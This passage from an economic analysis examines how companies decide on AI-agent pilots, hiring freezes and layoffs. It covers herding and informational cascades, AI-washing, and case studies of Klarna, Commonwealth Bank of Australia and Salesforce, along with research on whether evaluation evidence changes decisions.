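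Suppose two people in a department of ten spend a year writing down procedures and building test cases for an agent. If the other eight work as before, the department's measured output falls by 20%, because nobody counts the procedures and test cases, though they are valuable. If the agent then helps the ten people do the work of thirteen, measured output rises by more than 60% from its low point. That figure overstates the agent's benefit because it leaves out the year of preparation.

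Electricity followed a similar pattern. US factories could buy electric power from the 1880s, but the largest productivity gains came in the 1920s, after many factories had replaced a central engine with separate motors and rearranged their machines. Agents may spread much faster, since a company can rent one the day it decides to. But the company still has to decide what the agent may do, give it access to records and train people to check its output.

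Because of the J-curve, a company should not abandon a project merely because it makes no profit in the first year. But a failed investment also starts with a fall in productivity, so the J-curve is a poor defence of a project that is going badly. To tell whether a project is likely to recover, the company needs signs of progress that appear before profit, such as a rising success rate on its own test cases or less time spent on checking.

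The theory also makes early layoffs look worse. The people who know which supplier sends duplicate invoices are the ones who can write that down, build realistic tests and notice when an agent gets it wrong. A company that dismisses them first loses some of what it needs to make the agent useful.

### A pilot, a hiring freeze and a layoff

The threshold for acting now varies greatly between decisions. The invented figures below continue the example of ten jobs. In the pilot, an agent does a tenth of the work. In the hiring freeze, people leave gradually, so the savings and possible losses are both smaller than in the layoff.

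| Decision | Loss if agents disappoint (B) | Saving lost by waiting a year (D) | Probability needed to act now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | $50,000 | $100,000 | 33% |
| Hiring freeze | $500,000 | $500,000 | 50% |
| Layoff | $3 million | $1 million | 75% |

Even 33% is too strict for the pilot. Only a test on the company's own work can establish whether an agent can work with its suppliers and software, so waiting for the next RLI score won't settle the question. A pilot may be worth running even if it is likely to lose money, because the result could prevent a much larger mistake. The procedures and test cases will also be useful for the next model.

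A hiring freeze is easier to defend than a layoff because the company can end it in any month and keeps everyone who knows the work. But the harm from a freeze is easy to underestimate. A company that stops hiring juniors for three years will have fewer experienced employees later, much as hospitals would have had fewer radiologists if they had stopped training them. Managers can limit this risk by setting an end date and extending the freeze only if agents meet a stated success rate.

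The layoff needs the highest probability, and if agents are to work unattended, it also depends on the most demanding forecast. Continued doubling is impossible, which leaves three of the four RLI curves. All three reach the 55% needed for supervised work within a year, but only one reaches the 82% needed for unattended work by then. An executive who considered the three equally likely would put the chance of reaching 82% in a year at one in three, far below the 75% the layoff needs, even before allowing for differences between RLI projects and the company's own work. A smaller cut that leaves enough people to check the agents' output would need a less ambitious forecast.

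## Incentives to move before the evidence is in

Executives watch their competitors, worry about how a mistake would look, and answer to a board and shareholders. Any of these pressures can make an early decision attractive even when the evidence about agents is weak. The calculations for the pilot, the hiring freeze and the layoff included only what the company could gain or lose.

### Learning from other companies' choices

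An executive who can't judge agents directly may reasonably treat a competitor's decision to buy them as evidence that they work. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed how this inference can be wrong even if everyone reasons correctly.

In their model, applied to companies, firms decide in turn whether to adopt a technology that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each firm has some private evidence, such as a pilot, and sees whether earlier firms adopted, but not their evidence or their results. An informational cascade begins when a firm's best choice is to follow the earlier firms, whatever its own evidence shows.

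Suppose each pilot gives the right answer two times in three, and a firm follows its own pilot whenever the evidence is evenly balanced.

- Firm 1 has only its own pilot, so it adopts if the pilot went well.
- If firm 1 adopted, firm 2 can infer that firm 1's pilot went well. If firm 2's pilot went badly, the two results cancel out, so firm 2 follows its own pilot and rejects.
- If firms 1 and 2 both adopted, firm 3 knows of two good pilots. Even if its own went badly, the good results outnumber the bad, so it adopts.
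- Firm 4 learns nothing from firm 3, which would have adopted regardless of its pilot. Firm 4 therefore faces the same choice and adopts too, as does every later firm.

If firms 1 and 2 make different choices, their evidence cancels out and firm 3 is in the same position as firm 1. A cascade of adoption therefore starts as soon as adoptions outnumber rejections by two, and a cascade of rejection starts when rejections outnumber adoptions by two.

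Now suppose the technology is bad, so a pilot goes well only one time in three. The first two pilots both go well with probability 1/9, both go badly with probability 4/9, and disagree with probability 4/9, in which case the process starts again. If W is the probability that the firms end up adopting:

W = 1/9 + (4/9) × W, and therefore W = 1/5

In this model, a bad technology spreads to nearly every firm one time in five. In the original paper, when the overall evidence is evenly balanced, a firm tosses a coin instead of following its own evidence, which raises the figure to two in seven.

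A firm that relied only on its own pilot would adopt a bad technology one time in three, so copying others is still an improvement. But copying wastes most of the available evidence. If 101 firms pooled their pilots and followed the majority, they would adopt a bad technology less than one time in a thousand.

The same example shows why a long list of adopters may add little evidence.

| Firms that have adopted, with no rejections | Chance the technology is good, if each firm followed only its own pilot | Chance the technology is good, if later firms followed earlier ones |
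|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 89% | 80% |
| 5 | 97% | 80% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 80% |

The figure in the right-hand column would still be 80% after a hundred adoptions, so a buyer learns more by asking how many of a supplier's customers ran their own tests than by counting the customers.

*Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) explains that a small amount of new public information can end a cascade, because the cascade rests on so little evidence. Suppose a public test that is right nine times in ten indicates that the technology is bad. The chance that it's good then falls from 80% to about 31%, however many firms have adopted it. If executives act on capability claims mainly because others do, a credible low benchmark score should change many decisions.

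A public test can also do harm if it comes too early. If it appears before any firm has decided and is only slightly more accurate than a pilot, every firm's best choice is to follow it. They will then all be wrong roughly one time in three instead of one in five.

The cascade model fits AI adoption only partly. It fits in that companies often announce that they are adopting AI before they have results, so competitors see the decision first. But cascades don't form if choices reflect even small differences in evidence, and the size of a company's order, whether 50 licences or 5,000, shows how confident it is.

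Nobody seems to have tested whether a cascade explains companies' adoption of AI agents. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a study of free software on the download site CNET, where programs lost many downloads when they fell in the popularity ranking. The study's evidence favoured cascades over several other explanations. But downloading a free program is a much smaller decision than reorganising a department, so an executive has more reason to investigate first.

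### Being wrong with everyone else

Executives may also follow competitors to protect their reputations. Scharfstein and Stein (1990) argue in *Herd Behavior and Investment* that managers can have good reason to copy others' investments and ignore their own information, because they care how the labour market judges their ability.

Their argument assumes that able managers tend to notice the same things, while the judgements of less able managers are unrelated noise, so agreement is a sign of ability. If two managers make the same choice and it fails, observers may conclude that something unpredictable misled two competent people. In the lecture slides *Reputational Herding*, Moreno de Barreda (2011) calls this effect "share the blame".

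Suppose half of all managers are able. Able managers all reach the same judgement, which is right 80% of the time. The others guess. Two managers decide whether to back an AI project, and observers assume that both are following their honest judgement. The table shows the probability that observers then assign to the second manager being able.

| | Agreed with the first manager | Disagreed with the first manager |
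|---|---|---|
| The second manager was right | 65% | 53% |
| The second manager was wrong | 46% | 13% |

A manager who is wrong along with a competitor loses little, since observers initially rated the manager at 50%. Being wrong alone severely damages that rating, while being right alone earns little credit. If the second manager's own evidence contradicts the first manager's choice, and success and failure look equally likely, copying leads to an average rating of 55%, compared with 33% for dissenting. Observers who realise that managers copy one another would give less credit for agreement.

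Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment also titled *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that managers may copy one another even if able managers don't tend to make the same mistakes. The reason is that observers reward a manager for being right, while the company cares how much money it makes or loses. For example, suppose a project would earn $1 million if it worked and lose $2 million if it failed. After weighing a competitor's adoption against a disappointing pilot, a manager puts the chance of success at 60%. The company's expected result is:

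0.6 × $1 million − 0.4 × $2 million = −$200,000

The company should turn the project down, but a manager who wants to be right will approve it because success is still more likely than failure.

This theory predicts that some executives will adopt agents even after their own pilots have failed, and that a low benchmark score will have little effect unless the people who judge the executive know about it. An executive who refuses to buy agents because of a technical report that no director has read is still taking a personal risk. The same motive can delay adoption when few companies use agents, because an early adopter then risks being wrong alone.

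This is hard to test on AI adoption because outsiders rarely see executives' private doubts. Studies have found that security analysts' forecasting errors are correlated, which fits the theory. But analysts might also make similar errors because they read the same information.

### Copying under uncertainty

Executives may copy competitors without believing that agents work. In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued that organisations in the same field become similar partly because laws, powerful customers and shared professional training push them in the same direction. They also argued that organisations with unclear goals or a poor understanding of a technology imitate those they consider successful or legitimate. Consultants and employees who change jobs help spread the practices being imitated.

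A company that imitates others by appointing a head of AI and announcing an AI strategy shows investors, customers and job applicants that it's up to date. It can get this benefit even if its employees' work hardly changes and the organisation becomes no more efficient.

DiMaggio and Powell's account predicts that companies will copy prominent firms even if those firms do quite different work. It also predicts that they will copy what outsiders can see, such as a headcount target, more readily than what outsiders can't, such as a careful internal test. A benchmark score would have little influence on these companies, because their plans never depended on a particular success rate.

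Some of the evidence is consistent with these incentives. *Talk, Walk, and Market Response* (2026), a study of exaggerated AI claims in China, found that the number of listed companies mentioning AI in financial reports and investor briefings surged after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Clifford (2025) reports in *Goldman Sachs expects layoffs to keep rising* that executives at the US companies Amazon, Target and JPMorgan Chase have openly discussed how AI may limit the number of people they need. Clifford also quotes a Fortune colleague who wrote that having fewer employees was becoming "a badge of honor" among the heads of the largest US companies.

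Companies can start talking about AI at the same time without copying one another, because they are all responding to the same new products. Better evidence of copying would be that companies tend to act soon after prominent firms do, even in industries where AI is less useful.

### What investors reward

An executive who expects AI announcements to raise the share price has a more direct reason to act early. *When Managers Cover Their Posteriors* (Brandenburger et al., 1996) showed that managers who care about the current share price may do what the market favours, even if they have better information. Suppose investors believe that AI is profitable, but an executive's own pilot has failed. Investors can't see the pilot, so they may treat a decision not to use AI as bad management. The executive can avoid this by announcing an AI programme anyway.

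Investors don't seem to reward AI layoffs reliably. Clifford describes a Goldman Sachs analysis of layoffs announced in 2025. Shares have often risen after companies announced layoffs as part of strategic restructuring. But when companies attributed recent layoffs to benign causes, such as restructuring driven by automation, their shares fell by an average of 2%.

Goldman's analysts suspected that investors didn't believe the explanation. Capital spending, debt and interest costs had grown faster at the companies announcing layoffs than at comparable companies in the same industries, while profits had grown more slowly. The companies may therefore have needed to save money regardless of what AI could do.

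Ma (2026), in *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity*, describes a study of hundreds of AI investment and layoff announcements by US public companies over five years. The average share-price reaction to AI layoffs was close to zero, and more than half of the reactions were negative or close to zero, although shares in the payments company Block jumped. Ma's earlier research found that announcements of AI investment don't consistently raise share prices either.

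A more dramatic figure comes from the broadcaster CNBC, which followed 23 companies that had linked layoffs to AI. By mid-May 2026, 13 of them were trading below their price on the day of the announcement, and those 13 had fallen by about 25% on average, according to Briefs.co's *Most S&P 500 Companies That Cut Jobs For AI* (2026). This is weak evidence that the layoffs hurt the shares:

- If each share had been equally likely to rise or fall, 13 or more of the 23 would have fallen about a third of the time.
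- The 25% leaves out the ten companies whose shares had not fallen.
- Over several months, share prices also respond to sales, interest rates and the market as a whole.

An event study reduces the last problem by using only the days around an announcement and subtracting the price movement expected from the wider market's movement. If a share falls 3% on a day when the market's movement would lead us to expect a 2% fall, only the remaining 1 percentage point may be a reaction to the announcement.

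Executives may gain from mentioning AI even if the average share-price reaction is near zero. When a company has to cut jobs, its shares might fall further if it blamed weak sales instead. To measure that benefit, researchers would have to compare similar layoffs that companies explained in different ways. Executives may also expect a reward that rarely comes, because a jump like Block's is more memorable than many announcements with no effect.

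Boards and investors may also press for quick results once a company has spent heavily on AI. Ma found that announcements of AI job cuts and AI investment increased together, and thinks managers cut jobs to lower labour costs quickly and show a return. That is plausible, but the study used announcements, accounts and employee reviews, so it doesn't show what pressure executives felt. Both kinds of announcement might also have become more common because companies were using AI more.

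Such cuts may reduce the benefits of AI. Ma and colleagues analysed millions of reviews on Glassdoor, a website where employees rate their employers. Employees' comments about AI became much more negative after AI layoffs, and companies whose employees felt better about AI tended to be more productive. Higher productivity could partly explain the better feelings, since employees probably like AI more when it works well.

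The researchers also examined what managers said about AI in about 10,000 earnings calls. Managers were consistently optimistic, but their optimism had no significant relationship with productivity. An executive who listens to competitors' calls is therefore likely to hear optimism about AI whether or not it has made those companies more productive.

### AI as the stated reason

Some executives may decide to cut jobs first and choose the explanation afterwards. The main survey evidence for this is *The Great Turnover* (2026), a press release from the résumé-building website Resume.org, which surveyed 1,000 US hiring managers in December 2025. In the survey, 59% said they emphasised AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it "plays better with stakeholders" than citing financial constraints. Only 9% said AI had fully replaced some roles, while 45% said it had partly reduced the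 need for new hires and another 45% reported little or no effect on staffing.

The survey has appeared in several places, which can make the evidence look stronger than it is. A second careers website published the same figures, with the same spokesperson, and presented them as its own survey. HR Dive, a trade publication, reported that 59% of companies "frame" layoffs or hiring slowdowns as driven by AI, which is a stronger claim than saying they emphasise AI.

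There are several reasons to doubt the 59%:

- It combines 17% who said the description fitted exactly with 42% who said it fitted somewhat.
- The question seems to have combined a behaviour with a motive. A manager who emphasises AI for some other reason might still have agreed.
- Hiring managers don't necessarily decide on layoffs or know why their company made them.
- The respondents came from an online survey platform, and people on such platforms sometimes misstate their jobs.
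- Resume.org benefits from the publicity that a striking result attracts.

The figure is also hard to reconcile with the 4.5% of US job cuts that employers attributed to AI in 2025. That share should have been higher if most companies were blaming AI, although the count excludes hiring freezes and may miss what managers tell their own staff. The survey is reasonable evidence that some companies use AI as an excuse, but it does little to show that most do.

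By May 2026, AI had become the reason employers gave most often for job cuts, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *May Job Cuts Rise 16% from April* (2026). A count of stated reasons can't show whether AI was replacing more work by then or more companies were finding it a convenient explanation.

Zillman (2026) explains in *‘AI-washing’ and ‘forever layoffs’* that the research firm Forrester uses the term "AI-washing" for two practices. Some companies use AI to justify layoffs they are making for other reasons, while others cut jobs too early because they expect AI to make them more efficient. A good test might correct an executive's belief about AI in the second case. But if a company would have made the same cut anyway, no benchmark could have changed the decision, and at most a well-known low score could have made the public explanation less convincing.

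AI can also lead to job cuts because it is expensive. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told staff in June 2025 that the company expected efficiency gains from AI to reduce its corporate workforce. After Amazon announced 14,000 job cuts that October, Jassy attributed them to culture and too many layers of management. The company announced another 16,000 cuts in January 2026. Amazon was also looking for savings while it built data centres, and it expected capital spending to rise 60% in 2026, to more than $200 billion.

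Ma likewise found that some companies laid people off before investing in AI, to free up money for it. These companies could truthfully give AI as a reason for the layoffs without claiming that it could do anyone's job. A low benchmark score would not be evidence against these layoffs, though it might be a reason to reconsider the investment.

### When following competitors makes sense

An executive who follows competitors may understand agents' limits and still think that falling behind would cost more than a failed project. By the earlier rule, acting now makes sense if the probability that agents will work is above B / (B + D), where B is the loss if they disappoint and D is the cost of waiting. The risk of falling behind raises D, which lowers the probability needed.

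Suppose a failed pilot would cost $200,000, and a company that started late would lose customers worth $1.8 million. Running the pilot is worthwhile if the chance of success is above 10%. An executive who estimates the chance at 15% should go ahead, even though the pilot will probably fail. A low benchmark score would be a reason to stop only if it lowered the estimate below 10%.

This is a good argument for a cheap project, but its strength depends on D, the cost of falling behind, which is easy to exaggerate. That cost is high if competitors can tie customers into long contracts or gain experience that takes years to acquire. It is much lower if the company can rent the same agent a year later and catch up within months.

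The argument is harder to make for a layoff. In the earlier example, cutting ten jobs would lose $3 million if agents disappointed, and agents had about a one-in-three chance of being good enough to work unattended within a year. At those odds, waiting would have to cost more than $6 million to justify cutting now, but the assumed cost was $1 million. Competition can also be a reason to wait. If competitors cut their staff and the agents disappoint, a company that kept its own people can take on the customers those competitors can no longer serve.

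## What happened at companies that moved early

Klarna, Commonwealth Bank of Australia and Salesforce all used AI to reduce their customer service staff. Headlines in 2025 described the first two efforts as failures, while Salesforce describes its own as a success. The Remote Labor Index excludes customer service, so the closest public test of this work was Sierra's tau-bench. GPT-4o completed about 61% of its retail tasks in 2024.

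### Klarna

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later, launched a customer service assistant built on OpenAI's technology in early 2024. FF News' *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats* gives the company's figures for the first month. The assistant had 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of all Klarna's customer service chats, and did the work of 700 full-time employees. Customers were as satisfied with it as with human staff, and needed less than two minutes instead of 11. Klarna expected the assistant to add $40 million to its profit that year.

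The figure of 700 looks low given the other figures. If each conversation had taken a person 11 minutes, 2.3 million conversations would have needed about 2,600 full-time employees. Klarna may have allowed for people who handle several chats at once, or for conversations that needed little work.

The satisfaction figure is less convincing. Many customers had simple questions, such as whether they had paid, and the company's strategy is to give these to the assistant. If human agents get the harder questions, equal satisfaction doesn't show that the assistant could replace them.

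At Klarna, costs fell at first. *Klarna's AI Savings* (Wayt, 2024) reports that the company spent $140 million on customer service and operations in the first nine months of 2024, 14% less than a year earlier, while revenue rose 23%.

In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that focusing too much on cost could lead to "lower quality", according to CX Today's *Klarna Isn’t Backing Down from AI in Customer Service*. Klarna began recruiting so that customers could always reach a person. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* reports that the company hoped eventually to replace a few thousand outsourced workers with people who work from home and choose their own hours.

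Many headlines treated Klarna's decision to add people as proof that its AI assistant had failed. Siemiatkowski replied that Klarna was giving the assistant more work, according to OODA Loop's *Klarna CEO*. By November 2025, the company said the assistant was doing the work of more than 853 full-time employees and had saved about $60 million (CXM, 2025).

Siemiatkowski later said that nobody at Klarna had lost a job, because the company had bought less outsourced work and left vacancies unfilled (CX Foundation, February 2026). He said on a podcast that the outsourced workers had moved to other clients. He also credited AI with helping shrink Klarna from 7,000 employees to 3,000, according to Customer Experience Dive. But Finextra reports that Klarna went from 5,000 employees to 3,800 in the year before a 2024 announcement, so about half of the total reduction seems to have come before the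 assistant existed.

Klarna's more recent accounts show that customer service isn't getting cheaper overall. The company spent $58 million on customer service and operations in the second quarter of 2026, up from $51 million a year earlier (Klarna, 2026). Purchases through Klarna grew by 18% and active customers by 8%, so the cost fell by about 4% per dollar of purchases but rose by about 5% per customer. These figures include other operations, so they are only a rough guide to what the assistant saves.

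Klarna was still growing in the third quarter of 2026, when revenue rose 12% and its net loss shrank, according to Retail-News' *Payment* (2026). In November it opened a waiting list for a personal assistant that can shop and make bookings, as announced in *From returns to restaurant bookings* (2026).

If Siemiatkowski's account is right, the assistant handled simple questions well, but Klarna underestimated how much customers valued human help. Sierra published tau-bench after Klarna's launch. If the benchmark had been available earlier, Klarna might have learned from it not to leave complicated refunds to AI. But tau-bench used an AI model as the customer, so it couldn't measure how much real customers wanted to talk to a person.

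### Commonwealth Bank of Australia

In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank announced that it no longer needed 45 customer service jobs because of a new AI voice bot that sorted incoming calls, according to Information Age. These 45 were among 90 job cuts in total, according to the Cootamundra Herald.

Commonwealth Bank of Australia said the bot had reduced calls by about 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union disputed this and took a case to the workplace tribunal, according to People Matters' *Commonwealth Bank of Australia reverses plan to cut 45 customer service roles*. TechRadar's *Now that's an embarassing U-turn* reported the union's claim that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones.

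On August 21, after a three-week review, the bank reversed the decision. It admitted that the original assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" (Crozier, 2025, *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot*). The bank apologised and let the employees stay, move to another job or leave.

Even the bank's own figure was weak support for the cuts. If the 45 employees each worked 38 hours a week, they provided 1,710 hours in total. Handling 2,000 fewer calls would free up that much time only if each call took about 51 minutes. Some employees may have had other duties, but then the bank also needed to know who would take those over.

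The public dispute is mostly about call volume, so the bank's clearest mistake was its staffing forecast. TechRadar blamed the bot, saying it could not do the employees' work, but call volume can rise for other reasons even when a bot sorts every call correctly. The episode lasted about a month, too short to show how well the bot worked in the long run.

A benchmark would not have predicted this result, because benchmarks don't measure how many people will phone a particular bank. The bank needed its own records of calls, waiting times and overtime from before and after it introduced the bot.

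### Salesforce

Salesforce sells business software, including an AI agent product called Agentforce, which it began using on its own customer help site in early 2025. Later that year, chief executive Marc Benioff said Agentforce had allowed the company to cut 4,000 customer support jobs, almost half the total. AI and people had each handled about 1.5 million conversations, according to ITPro's *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff says the company has cut 4,000 customer support*.

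Salesforce (2026) gave a gentler account in April 2026, saying it had moved hundreds of support engineers into other work and had not replaced some of the people who left. It also said that Agentforce had resolved 63% of 2.6 million conversations and that customers were as satisfied with it as with people.

Ferrazzi and Smith (2026) add in *AI's next act*, a Fortune commentary, that support cases fell by 8%, or more than 170,000, in a year and that Salesforce was saving $100 million a year.

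These results are good, but resolving 63% of 2.6 million conversations means about 1.6 million successes, nearly ten for every support case that disappeared. Salesforce was gaining customers, which hides part of the reduction in cases. But many people who asked Agentforce a question would probably never have contacted an employee. A company that assumes each resolved conversation saves an employee one conversation could therefore greatly overestimate how many jobs it can cut.

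An 8% fall in cases also can't explain why the support workforce shrank by almost half. The savings come to $25,000 for each of the 4,000 jobs, which is low if most were well-paid engineering jobs. Some of the jobs may have been in countries with lower wages, and the cost of running Agentforce may have offset part of the savings.

Salesforce continued to invest in AI customer service, agreeing in June 2026 to buy Fin, which makes a customer service agent, for about $3.6 billion (Salesforce, 2026). This might mean that its own Agentforce had weaknesses, or simply that Salesforce wanted Fin's technology and customers.

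Salesforce also continued to cut jobs. Stan (2026), in *Salesforce cuts 133 more jobs in its third 2026 round*, reports that the August cuts included technical-support engineers but the official filings didn't mention AI. The cuts were small for a company with about 80,000 employees. Kanchwala (2026), in *'To Say I'm Gutted Is An Understatement'*, describes another round in November. Salesforce had not disclosed its size.

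The agent succeeded by Salesforce's own measures, but its success may not have been the reason for all the job cuts. Salesforce sells the product, so it has a strong interest in making both the results and the cuts look like achievements of AI.

Agentforce's 63% resolution rate is close to GPT-4o's 61% on tau-bench, but the two figures measure different things. A score of 61% would have been a good reason to keep human support staff but not to reject the agent, because Agentforce can pass a difficult conversation to a person.

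### Successes in 2026

Salesforce also used an agent to pursue sales leads that its staff never had time for, such as people who had downloaded a document. Ferrazzi and Smith report that the agent worked on hundreds of thousands of these leads and "influenced" more than 3,200 sales opportunities.

If there were at least 200,000 leads, the agent influenced an opportunity for at most 1.6% of them. That could still be profitable, because nobody would otherwise have contacted these people and an unsuccessful message costs little. But "influenced" is a loose measure, since some customers might have bought anyway.

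Salesforce used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to move a program to a new system in 13 days instead of 231, according to Tech Times' *Salesforce Will Not Hire More Software Engineers Next Year* (2026). That is about 18 times as fast, but Benioff put the productivity gain at only 30%. A company that planned its staffing around this migration would expect far too much from its other projects. The best score on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified was about 80% early in the year, which was consistent with a gain but couldn't have predicted the time saved.

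Genpact, which helps other companies automate their operations, reports success with office work. About 40% of accounting entries in one of its legal entities now need no manual intervention, according to Mills (2026) in *Genpact Study Finds the Real AI Challenge Begins After Deployment*. To judge this result, a buyer would also need to know how many entries contain errors and how many went through automatically before Genpact introduced agents.

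### Job cuts and returns

The research firm Gartner surveyed 350 executives at companies with annual revenue of at least $1 billion. Among those whose companies had piloted AI or other autonomous technology, 80% reported workforce reductions (Angelo, 2026, *AI isn’t paying off in the way companies think*). Companies with high returns had cut jobs at nearly the same rate as those with small returns or worse results. Gartner found the highest gains at companies that used AI to make employees more productive rather than to replace them.

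Equal rates of job cuts among successful and unsuccessful companies are evidence against the idea that companies must cut jobs to profit from AI, but they don't show that job cuts have no effect on returns. Suppose cuts raise returns, but companies with poor results are more likely to make them because they need the money. The two effects could cancel out. Some cuts may also have been too recent to pay off, since a company pays severance before it sees the full savings.

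Genpact's survey covers 2,005 executives in 17 industries. Mills reports that 79% had agents in production, but only 20% used them broadly and consistently across several business functions. On average, 49% of the AI initiatives companies had funded over the previous two years had delivered the expected value.

The 49% covers AI initiatives of every kind, and some executives may have counted chatbots as agents, so it doesn't show that half of all agents fail. An initiative can also save money and still fall short of an unrealistic target. Only 15% of executives said their organisations had fully connected AI investments to specific lines in their profit-and-loss accounts, so many of the reported successes may be based on judgement.

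The most common obstacle, which 46% of executives named, was making use of the time AI saved. If an agent saves each of 20 employees two hours a week, the company has gained the equivalent of one full-time employee, but nobody's job has disappeared. The company benefits only if the employees do something useful with those hours or it can reorganise the work.

Genpact sells this kind of reorganisation, so it has a commercial interest in these findings. It also sponsored a Newsweek webinar that Mills's article promotes. Nearly half of the companies Genpact classes as "Leaders" connected AI's value to specific lines in their accounts, compared with 7% of the rest. That comparison deserves particular caution because Genpact now uses value as one of its criteria for choosing Leaders.

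The Glassdoor study by Ma and colleagues suggests that layoffs could reduce returns by making employees feel more negative about AI. Employees complained about poor training, weak leadership and few chances to learn new skills, but their comments about job security were the most negative.

Ma concludes that cutting jobs in the name of AI defeats its own purpose. The evidence that layoffs worsen employees' feelings about AI is fairly good, because the researchers looked at what changed after announcements. The evidence that worse feelings lower productivity is a correlation, and a badly managed company might have unhappy employees and low productivity whether or not it used AI. A more direct test would track productivity at companies that made AI layoffs and at similar companies that didn't.

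### Employment data

Employment data can show changes that companies don't announce. When a company such as Klarna buys less outsourced customer service, its own headcount stays the same, and any job losses happen at the contractor.

US payroll records show only a modest difference in employment growth between the occupations most and least exposed to AI. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) follows a fixed group of 25,000 companies that employed 4.6 million people in the sample in November 2022. Since then, employment has grown by 1.1% a year in the most exposed occupations and 2.0% a year in the least exposed. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment in the most exposed occupations has fallen by 3.8% a year, with substantial declines for some groups, including young customer service workers.

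The researchers also found that employment among young workers fell or grew more slowly in occupations where people mostly use AI to take over whole tasks. They found no clear relationship in occupations where people mostly work with AI. This fits the idea that AI is replacing some junior work, but other research gives reasons to doubt it. The Stanford report cites a Danish study that found a similar pattern by age but no link to whether employers encouraged AI use, and another study that found remote work could explain the decline in junior hiring.

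### Which results become public

Reversals attract more attention than decisions that stand. Suppose 1,000 companies cut customer service jobs because of AI, and 100 of them later rehire. If journalists cover half of the reversals but only one in twenty of the other 900 companies, they will write about 50 reversals and 45 companies that kept their cuts. Someone who relied on these stories would think more than half of the companies had rehired, when only 10% had.

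A company may never reverse job cuts that didn't work, even if customers wait longer, get worse answers and gradually leave. It may not know that AI caused the losses, and it has little reason to publish them. Successes can also go unreported, since a company whose agent saves money on invoices may not want to tell its competitors. Sellers of AI do publicise their successes, which is one reason so much detail is available about Salesforce and Genpact.

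Larger surveys are less skewed toward newsworthy cases, but they still compare companies that chose different policies. A company that cuts jobs may have falling sales, a new chief executive or unusually routine work, and any of these could affect its later results. Commonwealth Bank could have learned more by sending a random half of its calls through the voice bot for a few months and comparing the staff time each half needed. That would have separated the bot's effect from a general rise in calls, and the bank could have done it before deciding on any job cuts.

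## Which evaluation reports would change a decision

Commonwealth Bank could have tested its voice bot on a random half of its calls, but a test like that helps only if someone acts on the result. Most experiments on whether evidence changes decisions took place in government, and their results are mixed.

### Mayors and city departments

The most encouraging experiment, reported in *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021), took place at a 2016 conference for recently elected Brazilian mayors. The researchers invited 881 of 1,818 mayors, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session about letters that remind people to pay their taxes. A presenter explained what randomised trials of such letters had found, and the mayors received a printed summary. Between 15 and 24 months later, 32% of municipalities in the control group were sending tax reminders. Attending the session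 raised that rate by 10 percentage points.

Only 37.9% of the invited mayors attended, so the invitation itself raised adoption by about 4 points. The researchers chose tax reminders partly because they are cheap and simple, and adopting them is much easier than giving up a planned saving because of a disappointing test.

In a separate experiment, 764 local officials could learn the results of studies on early childhood programmes. Most changed their beliefs after seeing a result, though about a quarter did not. The officials also paid too little attention to sample size. A Colombian study had 10.9 times as many participants as a Jamaican one, so under the researchers' model it deserved 10.9 times as much weight relative to the officials' existing beliefs, but they gave it only 1.8 times as much. If executives react similarly, they will give a test on ten jobs too much weight compared with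 a test on a hundred, so a report on a small test should give the range of success rates consistent with its result.

Good results had much less influence in the United States. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) followed up 73 randomised trials that 30 cities had run with a team of behavioural scientists. The trials tested messages to residents, such as a simpler letter about an unpaid fine. Although the cities had helped design the messages and received a short, non-technical report on the results, they later used the tested message in only 27% of cases. A policy brief by DellaVigna and colleagues gives the details.

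| Type of trial | Share of trials whose message the city adopted |
|---|---|
| The message had no effect or a negative one | 25% (4 of 16) |
| It had a positive effect that was not statistically significant | 25% (6 of 24) |
| It had a positive and statistically significant effect | 30% (10 of 33) |
| The city had not sent this kind of message before | 12% (6 of 52) |
| The trial changed a message the city already sent | 67% (14 of 21) |

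A city that already sent a letter every year only had to change the wording. A new letter needed someone to take responsibility for sending it, and usually nobody did. DellaVigna and colleagues found the same gap between existing and new messages for emails and other online communications, which cost almost nothing to send, so printing and postage don't explain it. Forgetting doesn't seem to explain it either, since 14 of the 15 staff members who mentioned the results remembered them correctly.

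Evidence seemed to matter where a routine existed. In the 21 trials that changed an existing message, cities adopted nine of the ten messages with a statistically significant benefit and five of the other eleven. These numbers are small, so the difference is only suggestive. City employees said that priority from decision-makers would help them most in adopting successful messages, and they rated stronger evidence and reminders as least helpful.

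A company can apply this by timing its test of an agent to inform a decision it already has to make, such as whether to renew a software contract or approve next year's headcount. If the result arrives at another time, probably nobody will be responsible for acting on it.

### Companies that ignored a public experiment

One well-documented case suggests that many companies respond to good evidence no better than cities do, even though ignoring it costs them money. In 2013, researchers published an experiment on the ads that eBay bought for searches of its own name. The ads attracted plenty of clicks but brought almost no extra visitors, because people searching for eBay would have clicked the free link below. eBay stopped buying them and saved more than $50 million a year. The *Harvard Business Review*, the BBC and *The Economist* all covered the story.

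*Firms' Reactions to Public Information on Business Practices* (Rao and Simonov, 2018) used Bing data to study how other advertisers reacted. Among companies that, like eBay, had no competitors regularly advertising on their name, an estimated 11% stopped buying advertisements on their own name. Companies did not start running more experiments of their own, although they only had to pause the advertisements for a while and count visitors.

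Of the 395 companies that faced little competition, 72% had at some point changed their advertising sharply enough to estimate its effect from their own data. But those whose data showed almost no benefit advertised just as much afterwards as those whose data showed a large one.

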